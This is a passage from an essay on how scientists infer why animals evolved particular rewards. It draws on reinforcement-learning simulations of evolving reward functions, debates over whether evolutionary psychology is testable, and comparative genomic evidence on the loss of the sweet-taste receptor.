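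| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

An agent that found only eating rewarding typically ate one worm and then got stuck. Its model led it to expect food where it had found food before, but the next worm never appeared there. Even moving at random worked far better. With the best reward, which gave novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, the agent explored the corridors systematically for its whole life.

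Engineers sometimes add "shaping" rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and whose influence disappears as the agent learns. They wouldn't have helped here, because under the agent's faulty model, the best plan for earning a reward for eating was the one that got it stuck. The agent needed a reward that permanently changed its plan.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used the same corridors but varied the learner instead of the task. They let the agent see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that looked no steps ahead moved at random whatever its reward was. An agent that looked eight or more steps ahead could always plan its way to the worm, and no reward did better than one given only for eating. Between these extremes, adding a reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases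 as much as letting the agent plan two steps further.

They also repeated the version with the invisible worm and added an agent that kept track of where it had already looked. This agent ate 0.115 worms per step. The forgetful agent ate 0.075 with the novelty reward and almost nothing when rewarded only for eating. The novelty reward therefore made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory.

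### Working back from a reward

In all of these experiments only food counted towards fitness, yet the best reward functions also involved thirst, boxes or novelty. The best reward depends on how fitness is measured, on the range of environments and on the learner's limits, so we can't tell from a present reward how it helped in the past unless we also know about the environments and the learner. In the agent that cared seven times as much about novelty as about food, the novelty reward was there because it helped the agent get food. Someone who saw only the agent's present reward might wrongly suppose that its ancestors had gained something from discovery besides food.

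Different histories can also favour the same reward. Agents that could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead did better with a reward for novelty, and so did agents that planned well but couldn't see the worm. An investigator could tell these cases apart by testing what a present-day agent sees and how far ahead it plans, if neither has changed. Biologists can likewise test the senses and learning abilities of living animals, but not the range of environments their ancestors lived in. If food had been in the north-east corner in every life, a liking for north-east corners might have served the agents very well, but an investigator who saw them only on a new grid would find it baffling.

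Psychologists distinguish doing something for its own sake from doing it to get a particular result. Singh and colleagues think the difference is only one of degree. Sex is more closely connected with leaving descendants than childhood play is, but both only predict reproductive success, and selection can make either rewarding. If they are right, explanations of why animals like exploring and why they like sugar face the same problem of evidence, but exploring has more steps between the reward and the benefit, so its explanation could go wrong in more places.

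### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

A computer scored all these reward functions and picked the winner, but wolves and people evolved without any such score. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes a simulation that also had none. Its agents moved around a flat, walled space, gained energy from food, and lost it by moving and, more slowly, by staying alive. An agent with little energy was more likely to die, and one with a lot was more likely to have a child. The child inherited its parent's reward function with small random changes, and occasionally large ones, but nothing its parent had learned.

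In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, an agent's reward at each step was w₁ × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w₂ × (force used to move), and only the two weights evolved. Both started near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for nearly all agents in all five runs, and usually above 4, with a maximum of 10. When the weights changed by mutation alone, they spread in every direction, so chance is not a good explanation for the positive food weights.

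The weight for movement, by contrast, became slightly negative in three runs and strongly positive in the other two, although the conditions were the same. One would expect a slightly negative weight if it helps agents save energy. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a liking for movement gets newborn agents to explore before they have found any food, but they didn't test this.

They also varied the environment. In a smaller space with the same food supply, agents ate more than four times as much per step, but their liking for food stayed weak. Nearly any agent could survive there, so selection was weak. Almost nothing evolved when the food was concentrated in the centre, perhaps because where an agent was born mattered more than what it liked. But when the food moved from corner to corner, the weight for movement became mostly negative in all five runs.

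Some of the evolved rewards were odd. When Kanagawa and Doya added food with little energy in it, some populations evolved to like it and others to dislike it. They then tried poisonous food, which reduced an agent's energy. In most runs the agents evolved a liking for the poison, though a weaker one than for normal food. We know the poison gave the simulated agents no energy, but a biologist who found such a liking in an animal might look for a hidden benefit. The liking might have persisted because it did too little harm for selection to remove it, or it might have helped indirectly, for instance by getting young agents to move. Rerunning the simulation with the reward weight for poison fixed at zero would help to decide between these explanations.

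Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators, whose rewards also evolved. Prey could now inherit a positive or negative reward for seeing a predator, and another for seeing fellow prey. A negative reward for seeing predators, which the researchers treat as fear, often evolved. But in two of the five runs, most prey evolved to find the sight of predators rewarding. They also found the sight of other prey strongly rewarding, and Kanagawa and Doya suspect that staying in groups had replaced fear as a defense against predators.

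They found some support for this within a single run, where the prey split into two lineages halfway through. One lineage kept to larger groups, while the other was more solitary and turned away from predators more sharply. Both survived for millions of steps, and the solitary lineage eventually became more numerous. Two animals of the same species, with the same predators and food, can therefore inherit opposite rewards because each reward works with a different way of life.

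Giving the predators wider mouths made them better hunters and led to stronger fear in the agents. No fear evolved when the predators were replaced with pits that took ten units of energy from an agent. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting matters for the evolution of fear, but the pits neither chased the agents nor ate them, and either difference could explain the result. Testing predators that kill but never move, or pits that move, would help separate the effect of being chased from the effect of being eaten.

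The formula takes the range of environments, P, as given, but a prey animal's environment includes predators and other prey whose rewards are also changing. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that rewards that evolve in this way need not settle at a fixed point. An animal's present rewards may therefore suit an earlier stage of the contest. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, similarly says that the rewards behind behaviour are hard to identify in complex environments partly because goals keep changing as the environment does.

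### Whether reward is the right unit

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept that an animal's rewards ultimately come from evolution, but they object to describing selection as a search for the best. In their view, selection applies only a minimal criterion, surviving long enough to reproduce. Birds can fly, see and hear well although nothing scored them on each ability. Hamidi and Deacon borrow the economist Herbert Simon's word "satisfice", which means to do well enough rather than as well as possible. If they are right, we can't assume that an animal's rewards were the best available to its ancestors.

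Selection can't be only a matter of passing a threshold, though. Of two wolves that both live long enough to breed, one may leave six pups and the other two, and selection can act on that difference. Singh and colleagues also say that their argument requires only that some rewards do better than others, not that they be optimal. In the simulated populations, which had no score to maximise, a strong liking for normal food evolved every time unless food was too easy to get, while the rewards for poor food and poison varied from run to run. So reasoning from what would have been best is probably most reliable for rewards that made a large difference to survival, and unreliable for the rest.

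Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that a single number can represent everything an animal pursues. Mathematicians have shown that maximising one number can express any goal only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, which fail if, for example, some options can't be compared at all. A rival family of theories starts from homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its water, energy, temperature and so on within safe limits. On these theories, an animal finds things rewarding because they bring such quantities back towards where they should be, so how rewarding sugar is depends on how hungry the animal is. The framework can allow for this, since the rewards in the water experiment depended on hunger and thirst, but it still needs a single scale on which to compare a drink with a meal.

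Hamidi and Deacon's most speculative suggestion is that something like natural selection also happens inside a brain during a single lifetime. Patterns of neural activity might copy themselves with variations and compete, and the winners might serve as new reward functions. Both admit that these mechanisms are hypothetical. If the mechanisms exist, an animal could have a reward that was selected even though no ancestor had more young because of it. Showing that the animal hadn't learned the reward in the ordinary way would then no longer be enough to show that it had inherited it.

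### What a simulation can establish

Kanagawa and Doya used simulation partly because it is hard to observe rewards evolving in real animals. A simulation can show that a certain history would be enough to produce a certain reward. The worm experiment, for example, showed that selection for eating alone can favour an agent that cares mostly about novelty, which someone could reasonably have doubted beforehand. Simulations can also refute claims that an outcome is inevitable. In two of Kanagawa and Doya's five runs, movement became pleasant, which refutes the plausible claim that movement must become unpleasant wherever it uses energy. We can't infer from either kind of result what happened to the ancestors of any real animal.

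The researcher also decides what can evolve and in what environment. Singh and colleagues made boxes close slowly enough that running between them would be worthwhile. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and the walk to the other box takes fewer. If the boxes closed much faster, loitering would be the better policy. Kanagawa and Doya likewise set energy use at a level their agents could survive, after finding that doubling the energy used for movement wiped out all ten of their trial populations. Such choices are legitimate, but a result that depends on them supports a claim about real animals only if someone can find out what the corresponding energy use and delays were.

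A liking for sweetness might well evolve both in simulated apes that search for fruit and in simulated infants that have to learn to drink milk. That would show that either explanation could work, but it would give no reason to prefer one. The simulations would be more useful if they led to different patterns that researchers could look for in living animals. For example, the liking might fade after weaning in the milk simulation but not in the fruit one.

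## How a claim about past selection is tested without a record of the past

Suppose researchers looked for that pattern and found that the liking for sweetness does not fade after weaning. This would seem to count against the milk explanation. But someone who believed that explanation could answer that liking sweetness did adults no harm, so selection never removed it. That answer might be true, but the same person would also have claimed success if the liking had faded.

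In a 1979 paper, Gould and Lewontin accused biologists of habitually replacing each failed adaptive story with another, never considering that the trait may not be an adaptation at all. They said they would object less if the approach "could lead in principle to its rejection for want of evidence". Gould had already called such explanations "just-so stories", after Kipling's book, and critics still use the phrase against evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the human mind by past selection.

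In 1966 the biologist George Williams complained that biologists called things adaptations too freely. A flying fish, for example, needs no adaptation for falling back into the water, because gravity is enough. Williams wanted biologists to use the word only for traits that do a particular job reliably, economically and efficiently, with a precision that luck could not plausibly explain.

Replacing a failed hypothesis is common and legitimate in science, but the data that suggested the new hypothesis can't also count as a test of it. *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable* (Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues, 2026) defends an example from the work of David Buss, one of its co-authors. In 1990 Buss and a colleague predicted that spreading rumours of a rival's promiscuity would damage the rival in every kind of competition for a mate. Six years later Buss and David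 Schmitt reported that the tactic works for women competing for a long-term partner, but that such rumours might make a rival more attractive to men who want something brief. They changed the theory accordingly. The new version predicts that the tactic works better in long-term than in short-term competition, and a new sample of people could fail to show that difference.

### Predictions that rivals share

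An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first. Philosophers call this the law of likelihood. In symbols, an observation E favours H₁ over H₂ if and only if:

Pr(E | H₁) > Pr(E | H₂)

Pr(E | H₁) is the probability of observing E if H₁ is true. The ratio of Pr(E | H₁) to Pr(E | H₂), where H₂ is a rival hypothesis, measures how strongly E favours H₁ over H₂.

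Newborns make pleased faces when given sugar water. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the probability of these faces is 0.9 if selection favoured a liking for sweetness because of fruit, 0.9 if it did so because of milk, and 0.1 if babies have to learn the liking from the food around them. The faces then support fruit over learning by a factor of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, but they don't support fruit over milk at all, because that ratio is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. Repeating the study in fifty countries wouldn't help separate fruit from milk, because multiplying fifty ratios of 1 still gives 1.

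Suppose that a species has almost no sugar in its milk, but its adults eat fruit. If the probability that these adults like sweetness is 0.8 on the fruit explanation and 0.2 on the milk explanation, then finding that they like it favours the fruit explanation by a factor of 4, and finding that they don't favours the milk explanation by the same factor. In other cases the two factors may differ, but if one result favours a hypothesis over its rival, the opposite result favours the rival.

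Which hypothesis to believe depends on how likely each one seemed before the observation, as well as on the ratio. Someone who began by thinking milk ten times as likely as fruit should still think it two and a half times as likely after an observation that favours fruit by a factor of 4.

Conway and Schaller (2002), in *On the Verifiability of Evolutionary Psychological Theories*, give a real example of two theories that make the same prediction. On one theory, ancestral men did best by choosing fertile partners and ancestral women by choosing partners who could provide for their children. On the other, men hold more power in present-day societies, so men look for someone to fill a subordinate role such as housekeeping, and women look for someone with resources. Both theories predict that men prefer younger partners and women older ones. If nobody had found such a preference, that would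 have counted against both theories, so Conway and Schaller correctly conclude that the evolutionary theory is just as falsifiable as its rival. But people do have the preference, and because both theories predict it, the finding doesn't favor either one.

The same arithmetic shows what is wrong with a story that people can adjust to fit any result. Suppose a liking might be strongest at any of five ages. A vague hypothesis gives each age a probability of 0.2, while a rival gives one age a probability of 0.8. If the liking is strongest at that age, the evidence favours the rival by a factor of 4. But if supporters of the vague hypothesis wait for the result and then adopt whichever version fits, that version can seem to have predicted the result with certainty. This is probably the best way to understand Gould and Lewontin's complaint.

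### What different kinds of evidence can exclude

Williams's criteria concern the fit between a trait and a task. Costello and colleagues describe an unusually exact prediction that Lewis and colleagues based on such a fit in 2015. Pregnancy moves a woman's centre of mass forward and strains her lower back, and a suitable curve in the spine reduces the strain. Lewis and colleagues took the best angle, 45.5 degrees, from orthopaedic studies and predicted that men would find backs close to that angle most attractive. They tested this with altered pictures of women, and men did prefer backs close to that angle. Few rival hypotheses would have predicted that number. But if women's backs typically curve at about that angle, a general preference for average looks would predict the same result.

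A close fit makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it could still come from learning, as a good typist's skill does. The argument also depends on the task having mattered in the past. In this case, back strain must have left ancestral women with fewer children, either directly or by reducing their food or safety enough to have the same effect.

Present-day evidence can sometimes defeat a design argument without any investigation of the past. Nettle and Scott-Phillips (2023), in *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?*, discuss a simple explanation of obesity, on which sweet and fatty foods were so scarce that our ancestors never evolved any limit on their appetite for them. However scarce sugar once was, this explanation is wrong about appetite, because researchers have known for decades that people have mechanisms that regulate how much sugar they consume. Obesity in rich countries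 also mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, while people who can afford whatever food they like are more often slim. Nettle and Scott-Phillips think a different evolutionary explanation would do better, in which appetite responds to how reliable the food supply is.

Comparing species can separate factors that nearly always go together. In most animals, females invest more in their young and are choosier about mates, so either being female or investing more could explain the choosiness. In Mormon crickets, red phalaropes and some pipefish and seahorses, males invest more. Costello and colleagues report that these males are choosier than the females, who compete for them. This supports the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that investment explains which sex is choosier.

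Biologists who make such comparisons have to correct for shared ancestry. Suppose ten species of fruit-eating monkey like sugar and ten species of leaf-eating monkey don't. If all the fruit-eaters inherited both their diet and their liking for sugar from a single ancestor, the twenty species aren't twenty independent pieces of evidence, because the diet and the liking may have arisen together only once, by chance. If a lineage has a one-in-two chance of acquiring the liking whatever it eats, it isn't surprising that one lineage took up fruit and came to like sugar. But if five lineages took up fruit separately, the probability that all five would come to like sugar by chance is only 1/32. Biologists therefore need a reliable family tree, and they have to assume that each lineage's ancestors ate roughly what the tree and the living species indicate.

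Humans are a single species, so one way to test an explanation of a human trait is to see whether a pattern in other animals extends to us. Lang, Sober and Strier (2002), in *Are human beings part of the rest of nature?*, distinguish unified explanations, which attribute a human trait to causes that also operate in other species, from disunified ones, which attribute it to causes found only in humans. They argue that researchers should test the two against each other. Suppose, for example, that liking for sugar rises steadily across primates with the share of fruit in their diet. If humans like sugar about as much as other primates with a diet like our ancestors', no special explanation is needed for humans. If humans like it far more, that is evidence against the unified explanation. The same test applies to the claim that culture has made humans an exception. But the test requires an estimate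 of how much fruit our ancestors ate, which is hard to get.

DNA is the closest thing to a record of past selection. When a useful variant spreads quickly, the DNA on either side of it spreads with it, so members of the population become unusually alike in that region. An unusually large number of changes along one lineage can also indicate selection. These traces can make drift an unlikely explanation, but only if biologists know enough about past population sizes, because a population that shrinks to a few individuals and then recovers also loses variation.

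It is much harder to tell from DNA what selection was for. People with certain rare mutations in the gene FOXP2 have trouble with language, and stretches of DNA that regulate this gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage. But the anthropologist Edward Hagen points out in ProSocial World's *Is evolutionary psychology impossible* that the gene has several effects, and selection may have acted on one unrelated to language. Genes for taste receptors are more promising, because biologists know what the receptors detect.

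An optimality model calculates which version of a trait would do best, given certain costs and benefits. Biologists have used such models to study how much fat a bird should carry, since a fat bird is less likely to starve but easier for a hawk to catch. Suppose a bird that carries x grams of fat has this total risk of dying in a winter:

0.04/x + 0.01x

The first term is the risk of starving and the second is the risk of being caught. The total is lowest at x = 2, where each risk is 0.02. With 1 gram or 4 grams the total is 0.05.

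If real birds carry 3 grams, the model seems to have failed. But changing its 0.04 to 0.09 would make 3 grams the best amount. The biologist can avoid adjusting the model to fit the result by measuring both risks before weighing the birds, or by checking whether birds carry more fat where food is less reliable and less where there are more hawks. Either would help to rule out hypotheses in which fat is unrelated to these risks. But nobody can measure the risks that ancestral animals faced. If food was once four times as unreliable, the first number was 0.16 and the best amount was 4 grams, so a bird that still carries that much today looks badly designed.

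Experiments on living populations can rule out more explanations than any of these, because an experimenter can change one thing at a time. Biologists could breed mice with a weak taste for sugar, release them with ordinary mice in an enclosure where fruit grows, and count the young. If the mice with the weak taste left just as many young, the fruit explanation would lose some support. But the result would apply to ancestral mice only if the fruit in the enclosure were about as sweet, as common and as hard to find as it was for them. Researchers have replayed evolution in bacteria, but nobody can do that with apes. Comparing the family sizes of people with stronger and weaker tastes for sugar would mostly measure the effects of living near supermarkets.

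### Three hypotheses that failed

Costello and colleagues cite a survey of 111 academics whose average agreement with the statement that evolutionary psychology's theories are unfalsifiable was 2.89 on a five-point scale. They try to show that the statement is mistaken by describing hypotheses that researchers have tested and rejected.

On one account, a hypothesis must meet two conditions to be falsifiable. First, its predictions must be explicit and concrete enough for evidence that people could feasibly collect to contradict them unambiguously. Second, the predictions must follow logically from the hypothesis, so that the hypothesis can't be true if a prediction is false. "Species change because animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives" fails the second condition if the prediction is that offspring will inherit a change made by an experimenter, because a believer could answer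 that animals pass on only changes that come from within. Adding that animals pass on changes caused by their surroundings would make the hypothesis falsifiable.

Their best-known example is the dual-mating hypothesis, which holds that women evolved to seek a reliable long-term partner but also, when fertile, good genes from other men. Around ovulation, women should therefore more strongly prefer traits that supposedly indicate good genes, such as masculinity, symmetry and dominance. Early studies found such shifts, but in 2014 two groups pooled the available studies and reached different conclusions. Gildersleeve and colleagues used 134 results from 50 studies and found small shifts when women judged men as short-term partners, while Wood and colleagues used 58 studies and found no significant shift.

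Many early researchers estimated ovulation from women's own reports of where they were in their cycle. In 2018 Jones and colleagues measured hormones in 584 women and found no connection between ovulation and a preference for masculine faces. That same year Jünger and colleagues used urine tests to identify ovulation in 157 women. When the women were fertile, they found men in general more attractive, with no particular shift toward masculine men. Steven Gangestad, one of the hypothesis's originators, and his colleagues wrote in 2023 that claims based on the early studies were probably too bold, though they doubted that there were no shifts at all.

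Costello and colleagues add that genetic studies found only about 1% to 2% of children had a father other than their mother's partner. They admit that this doesn't refute the hypothesis, because nobody had worked out what rate it predicts. Their treatment of intelligence is less satisfactory. They write that a stronger preference for intelligence around ovulation would have been "touted as major support" for the hypothesis. Researchers didn't find one, and Costello and colleagues suggest that intelligence may take too long to notice for it to affect brief relationships. But if finding a stronger preference would have been major support, not finding one must count somewhat against the hypothesis.

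The second hypothesis, from Randy Thornhill and colleagues, is that men have an adaptation that makes them more willing to commit rape when they have no other way to reproduce. In 1996 Lalumière and colleagues asked 156 heterosexual young men about their sexual history, their expected earnings and whether they had used force to obtain sex. Neither the men's expected earnings nor their parents' income was correlated with using force, and men who had more consensual partners were more likely to report having used it. Two later studies, one of Canadian men, had similar results. Prison statistics had seemed to support the hypothesis because convicted rapists are more often poor, but Costello and colleagues point out that rich and powerful men can more easily avoid conviction.

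These results are strong evidence that a lack of partners doesn't distinguish most men who commit rape from other men. They are weaker evidence against Thornhill's proposed adaptation, because his hypothesis is about how a man changes when his prospects get worse, and the studies compared different men. If domineering men tend both to have more partners and to use force, the correlation across men could be positive even if each man became more dangerous when he had no partner. The hypothesis could therefore be true even though the prediction was false, so the test doesn't meet the second condition. Researchers could come closer to meeting it by following the same men as their circumstances change.

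The third hypothesis is that genes for male homosexuality persist because gay men help their relatives to raise children. A man shares half his genes with his child, on average, and a quarter with his sibling's child. To make up for two children he doesn't have, he would need to be responsible for four extra nieces or nephews:

4 × 1/4 = 2 × 1/2

Some studies of fa'afafine in Samoa, who are male at birth, attracted to men and often live as women, found that they invested somewhat more in nieces and nephews than other men did. But studies in Canada, Japan, Spain, Britain and the United States found no such difference between gay and heterosexual men, and Bobrow and Bailey found in 2001 that gay men gave their siblings less money than heterosexual men did. Costello and colleagues say there is no evidence of an effect close to the required size.

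They also mention that families today may reject their gay sons, so present generosity might be a poor guide to the past. But past generosity would have to have been much greater to produce four extra children. The leading replacement explanation is that genes connected with male homosexuality increase the number of children that female relatives have. This is also a story about past selection, but it can be tested because it predicts that women who carry these genes have more children.

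### From present minds to past selection

In the first two cases, researchers tested a claim about what people are like now. If women's preferences don't shift around ovulation, there is no shift for past selection to explain. Conway and Schaller explain why such a test can falsify an evolutionary theory. The theory claims that certain selection pressures existed and that they produced a certain feature of the mind. No psychological study could refute the first claim, but the second is false if people don't have the feature.

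A positive result is less helpful. If the preferences had shifted as predicted, it would still have been unclear whether selection was responsible and, if so, whether good genes were the reason. Costello and colleagues accept that evolutionary hypotheses involve this "additional inferential step". Everyone already agrees that people like sugar, so the disagreement there is about the additional step, which these tests don't address.

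Conway and Schaller wrote a formula for how persuasive a result makes an ordinary psychological theory:

B = [a × (1 − a′)] × [b × (1 − b′)]

All the quantities on the right run from 0 to 1. Here a is how well the results match the tested hypothesis, and a′ is how plausible it is that something else explains them. Then b is how strictly the hypothesis follows from a broader theory about the mind, and b′ is how easily it would follow from some other theory. If a and b are 0.9 and a′ and b′ are 0.2, each bracket is 0.72 and B is about 0.52.

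To accept an evolutionary theory, scientists must also be persuaded that this history, and not some other, would have produced the mind that the psychological theory describes. This adds a third bracket to the formula. If it were also 0.72, the result would fall to about 0.37. If other histories would have led to the same mind just as easily, it would be close to zero, however good the experiments were. The formula describes how scientists become persuaded and doesn't calculate a probability, but it shows why someone can accept every finding about a preference and still doubt the explanation of how it evolved.

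Costello and colleagues propose combining evidence from experiments, other cultures, other species and child development, since none of these is decisive alone. This is sensible, but it won't help anyone choose between the fruit and milk explanations if both predict all the evidence.

Their account of disgust has a similar weakness. They say that people's ability to smell sickness in others supports the hypothesis that disgust evolved to protect against disease, but that lacking this ability would not have refuted it. Both statements can be true, but only if not finding the ability would be fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis. Suppose the ability has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Finding it multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 3, while not finding it would have divided them by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. Researchers who add up the successes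 and ignore all the small failures will end up much too confident.

### The matching problem

In *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), the philosopher Subrena Smith argues that evolutionary psychologists cannot take the additional step at all. They would have to match a mechanism in present-day minds with a particular ancestral mechanism, then show that it does what selection favoured the ancestral mechanism for doing, and that it does so because it is descended from that mechanism. She calls this the matching problem. Resemblance is not enough, because people in the Stone Age and people now could have developed similar minds by having similar experiences.

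In *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn't Possible* (2020), a summary for the website ProSocial World, Smith objects to inferring what mechanisms ancestral minds contained from the problems our ancestors faced, because one can always divide such a problem into smaller ones. Our ancestors might have had one mechanism for escaping from leopards, or separate ones for noticing a leopard, judging how far away it was and choosing where to run, and each of these tasks has parts of its own. If nothing determines how many mechanisms there were, there is no fact about which of them match ours. Nettle and Scott-Phillips also recognise that biologists may have divided up the problems of survival differently from how selection divided up the mind. They treat the assumption that the divisions match as a starting point, which researchers can give up if it doesn't lead to new discoveries.

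Hagen's best reply uses Smith's own example, the eye-blink reflex. Smith accepts that selection favoured the reflex for protecting the eye, partly because birds and all kinds of mammals have it. If that is good evidence, comparing species can show that our ancestors had a mechanism, even though reflexes don't fossilise. Hagen lists research of this kind on spatial memory, maternal care and avoiding disease. Smith had written that such comparisons are unreliable for human psychology because we have no very close living relatives and the relevant behaviour varies too much between species. She may be right about many kinds of behaviour, but this has to be shown for each of them, and it doesn't make the whole field impossible.

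Hagen admits that explanations of traits found only in humans are harder to test. Smith had pointed out that people can learn complicated mental abilities, such as reading, and Hagen imagines a world in which everyone reads and nobody remembers a time before writing. Evolutionary psychologists there would find that reading is complex, useful and universal, and would wrongly conclude that it was an adaptation. Hagen replies that scientists don't need direct evidence for everything a hypothesis implies, and should accept whichever hypothesis explains the evidence best. This is generally good advice, but in the imagined world it might well lead to the wrong answer. The researchers there would have no evidence of people who couldn't read, either from history or from a surviving society without writing.

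Costello and colleagues compare evolutionary psychology with cosmology, geology and archaeology, which also study the past. The comparison shows that a science can test claims about events nobody witnessed. But astronomers can see light that left distant galaxies billions of years ago, and geologists can study ancient rocks. Costello and colleagues call the design of the mind a "living fossil". That is true in the sense that selection helped to produce it, but the design has no date attached and doesn't preserve the variants that died out.

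Nettle and Scott-Phillips call the lack of evidence about extinct human relatives a "red herring". In their view, evolutionary psychologists want to know how the mind works now, and thinking about what its parts are for helps them form hypotheses. For example, guessing that a preference helped people avoid disease may lead a researcher to discover something about it that nobody would otherwise have looked for, and the discovery is worth having even if the guess about the past was wrong. This argument supports using evolutionary psychology to study present minds, but it doesn't help explain why people came to like sugar.

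Smith's conclusion is also narrower than the title of her paper suggests. In *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne observed that she doesn't object to studying the mind in light of evolution. She criticises a particular school, which holds that the mind consists of specialised mechanisms that have kept their functions since the Stone Age.

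The matching problem is fairly mild for sugar. Many other mammals like sweet things, so our ancestors very probably did too, and very probably passed the liking on to us. But that doesn't tell us whether the liking spread because of fruit, milk or both.

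## Three rewards whose evolutionary explanations have been tested

Some of the best evidence about why mammals can taste sugar comes from species that have lost the ability. Cats are indifferent to sugar because a gene needed to taste it is broken. If selection kept this gene working in other mammals because sugar mattered to them, lineages that switched to eating meat should have lost it more often than lineages that eat plants. Biologists have tested this prediction on hundreds of species. Researchers have also tested explanations of why people like drugs such as nicotine and why women have orgasms, but the evidence in those cases does much less to distinguish between competing explanations.

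### Sweetness

Mammals taste sugar with a receptor made of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, each named after the gene that encodes it. T1R3 also combines with a third protein, T1R1, to form the receptor for umami, the savoury taste of amino acids. A mutation that breaks the T1R2 gene therefore removes only sweetness, one that breaks T1R1 removes only umami, and one that breaks T1R3 should remove both.

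Mutations that break genes keep occurring. They disappear when the gene matters, because animals with the broken version leave fewer young, but they can spread by drift when it doesn't. So the prediction requires only that tasting sugar stopped helping cats, not that being unable to taste it ever helped them.

Policarpo, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire*, searched the genomes of 1,527 vertebrate species for taste and smell genes. When related species shared the same disabling mutation, the researchers counted one loss in a common ancestor, so a large family such as the cats counts only once. They found these independent losses among mammals:

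| Gene | Carnivore branches | Herbivore branches | Omnivore branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1R2 (sweet) | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| T1R1 (umami) | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| T1R3 (both) | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Carnivores make up about 30% of the mammals in the survey but account for 17 of the 25 losses of T1R2, and 63 of the 117 carnivorous species lack a working copy. To test whether chance could explain this, Policarpo and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations in which they disabled the gene on random branches of the mammalian family tree. Carnivores had 17 or more losses in only about five simulations.

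Carnivores haven't lost T1R1 more often than other mammals, which helps to rule out the possibility that they simply lost genes faster or had less use for taste of any kind. Seawater is also unlikely to explain the result. Whales and seals have no working T1R genes, and some biologists suggested that this was because salt masks other tastes. But the result holds when whales and seals are left out, and manatees and their relatives, which live in water and eat plants, have kept all three genes.

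Wolsan and Sato (2022), in *Role of feeding specialization in taste receptor loss*, looked more closely at a single order of mammals, the Carnivora. Most of its members hunt, but it also includes the giant panda and the red panda, which live on bamboo. Wolsan and Sato predicted that a species would have kept the sweet receptor if it ate plants, insects (which contain sugar) or a mixed diet. They predicted that it would have lost the receptor if it ate mostly other vertebrates, molluscs or crustaceans, or swallowed its food whole. They had clear enough evidence for 43 species:

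| Prediction from diet | Kept the sweet receptor | Lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Should keep it | 11 | 0 |
| Should lose it | 5 | 27 |

The 27 species that lost the receptor did so in 11 separate events. Cats have lost the sweet receptor but kept the umami one. The reverse is true of both pandas, and the bamboo they eat contains little that tastes of umami. This difference strengthens the case because it is hard to explain without referring to the animals' diets.

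The five species that kept the sweet receptor, contrary to the prediction, are the North American river otter, two weasels, the ferret and their South American relative, the lesser grison. Wolsan and Sato reply that a useless gene doesn't break at once. The common ancestor of living otters was probably eating fish or shellfish more than eight million years ago. Sea otters lost the receptor at least three million years after that, and neotropical otters at least five and a half million, through different mutations. The North American river otter may just not have lost it yet.

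This is plausible, but the same reply would work for any meat-eater that still has the receptor. Wolsan and Sato also allow for sugar-eaters that lack it, if their ancestors lost it while living on something else. The strongest evidence against their hypothesis would be a new loss in a lineage that was eating sugary food at the time. They found no such loss in the Carnivora. But Antinucci and Risso (2017), in *A Matter of Taste*, point out that horses have no working T1R2 although they eat plants, and that vampire bats have none although blood contains sugar.

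The nine losses of T1R3 on herbivore branches are also hard to explain, because losing that gene should also remove the ability to taste sweetness. Some of these losses may not be real. Wolsan and Sato found a mutation that appears to disable T1R3 in the red panda, yet red pandas can taste sweetness. Even if every exception is real, carnivores have lost T1R2 far more often than expected by chance. But because of the exceptions, a species' diet can't be reliably inferred from this gene alone.

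The receptor's proteins also occur outside the mouth, including in the gut and the pancreas, so selection may have preserved T1R2 because the gut needed to detect sugar, regardless of the gene's role in taste. This explanation is harder to exclude because it predicts the same losses, as a meat-eater's gut would also have little use for the gene. A mammal that swallowed fruit whole would help to separate the two explanations, but the whole-swallowers in Wolsan and Sato's study are seals and their relatives, which eat fish and molluscs.

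Birds provide a different kind of evidence, because some have regained the ability to taste sugar after their ancestors lost it. No living bird has T1R2, probably because a meat-eating ancestor lost it, but hummingbirds live largely on nectar. According to Antinucci and Risso, Baldwin and colleagues discovered in 2014 that the hummingbird's umami receptor had changed to respond to sugar. They built receptors that were part chicken and part hummingbird, and traced the change to 19 amino acids (the units of a protein) in T1R3. These changes also show signs of selection. A gene can break by accident, but so many changes are very unlikely to have produced a sugar detector in a nectar-feeding bird by luck.

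However, the hybrid receptors responded to sucrose only when they had all 19 of the hummingbird's amino acids. If the first few changes had no effect on tasting sugar, selection for tasting sugar can't have favored them. Perhaps their effects were too weak for the experiment to detect, or they spread for some other reason.

Songbirds also detect sugar with their umami receptor. Niknafs, Navarro and colleagues (2023) report in *The avian taste system* that songbirds, including species that don't feed on nectar, strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. The receptor changed early in songbird history, so a seed-eating songbird's preference for sugar may come from an ancestor with a different diet. A biologist who considered only the bird's current diet could easily get the explanation wrong.

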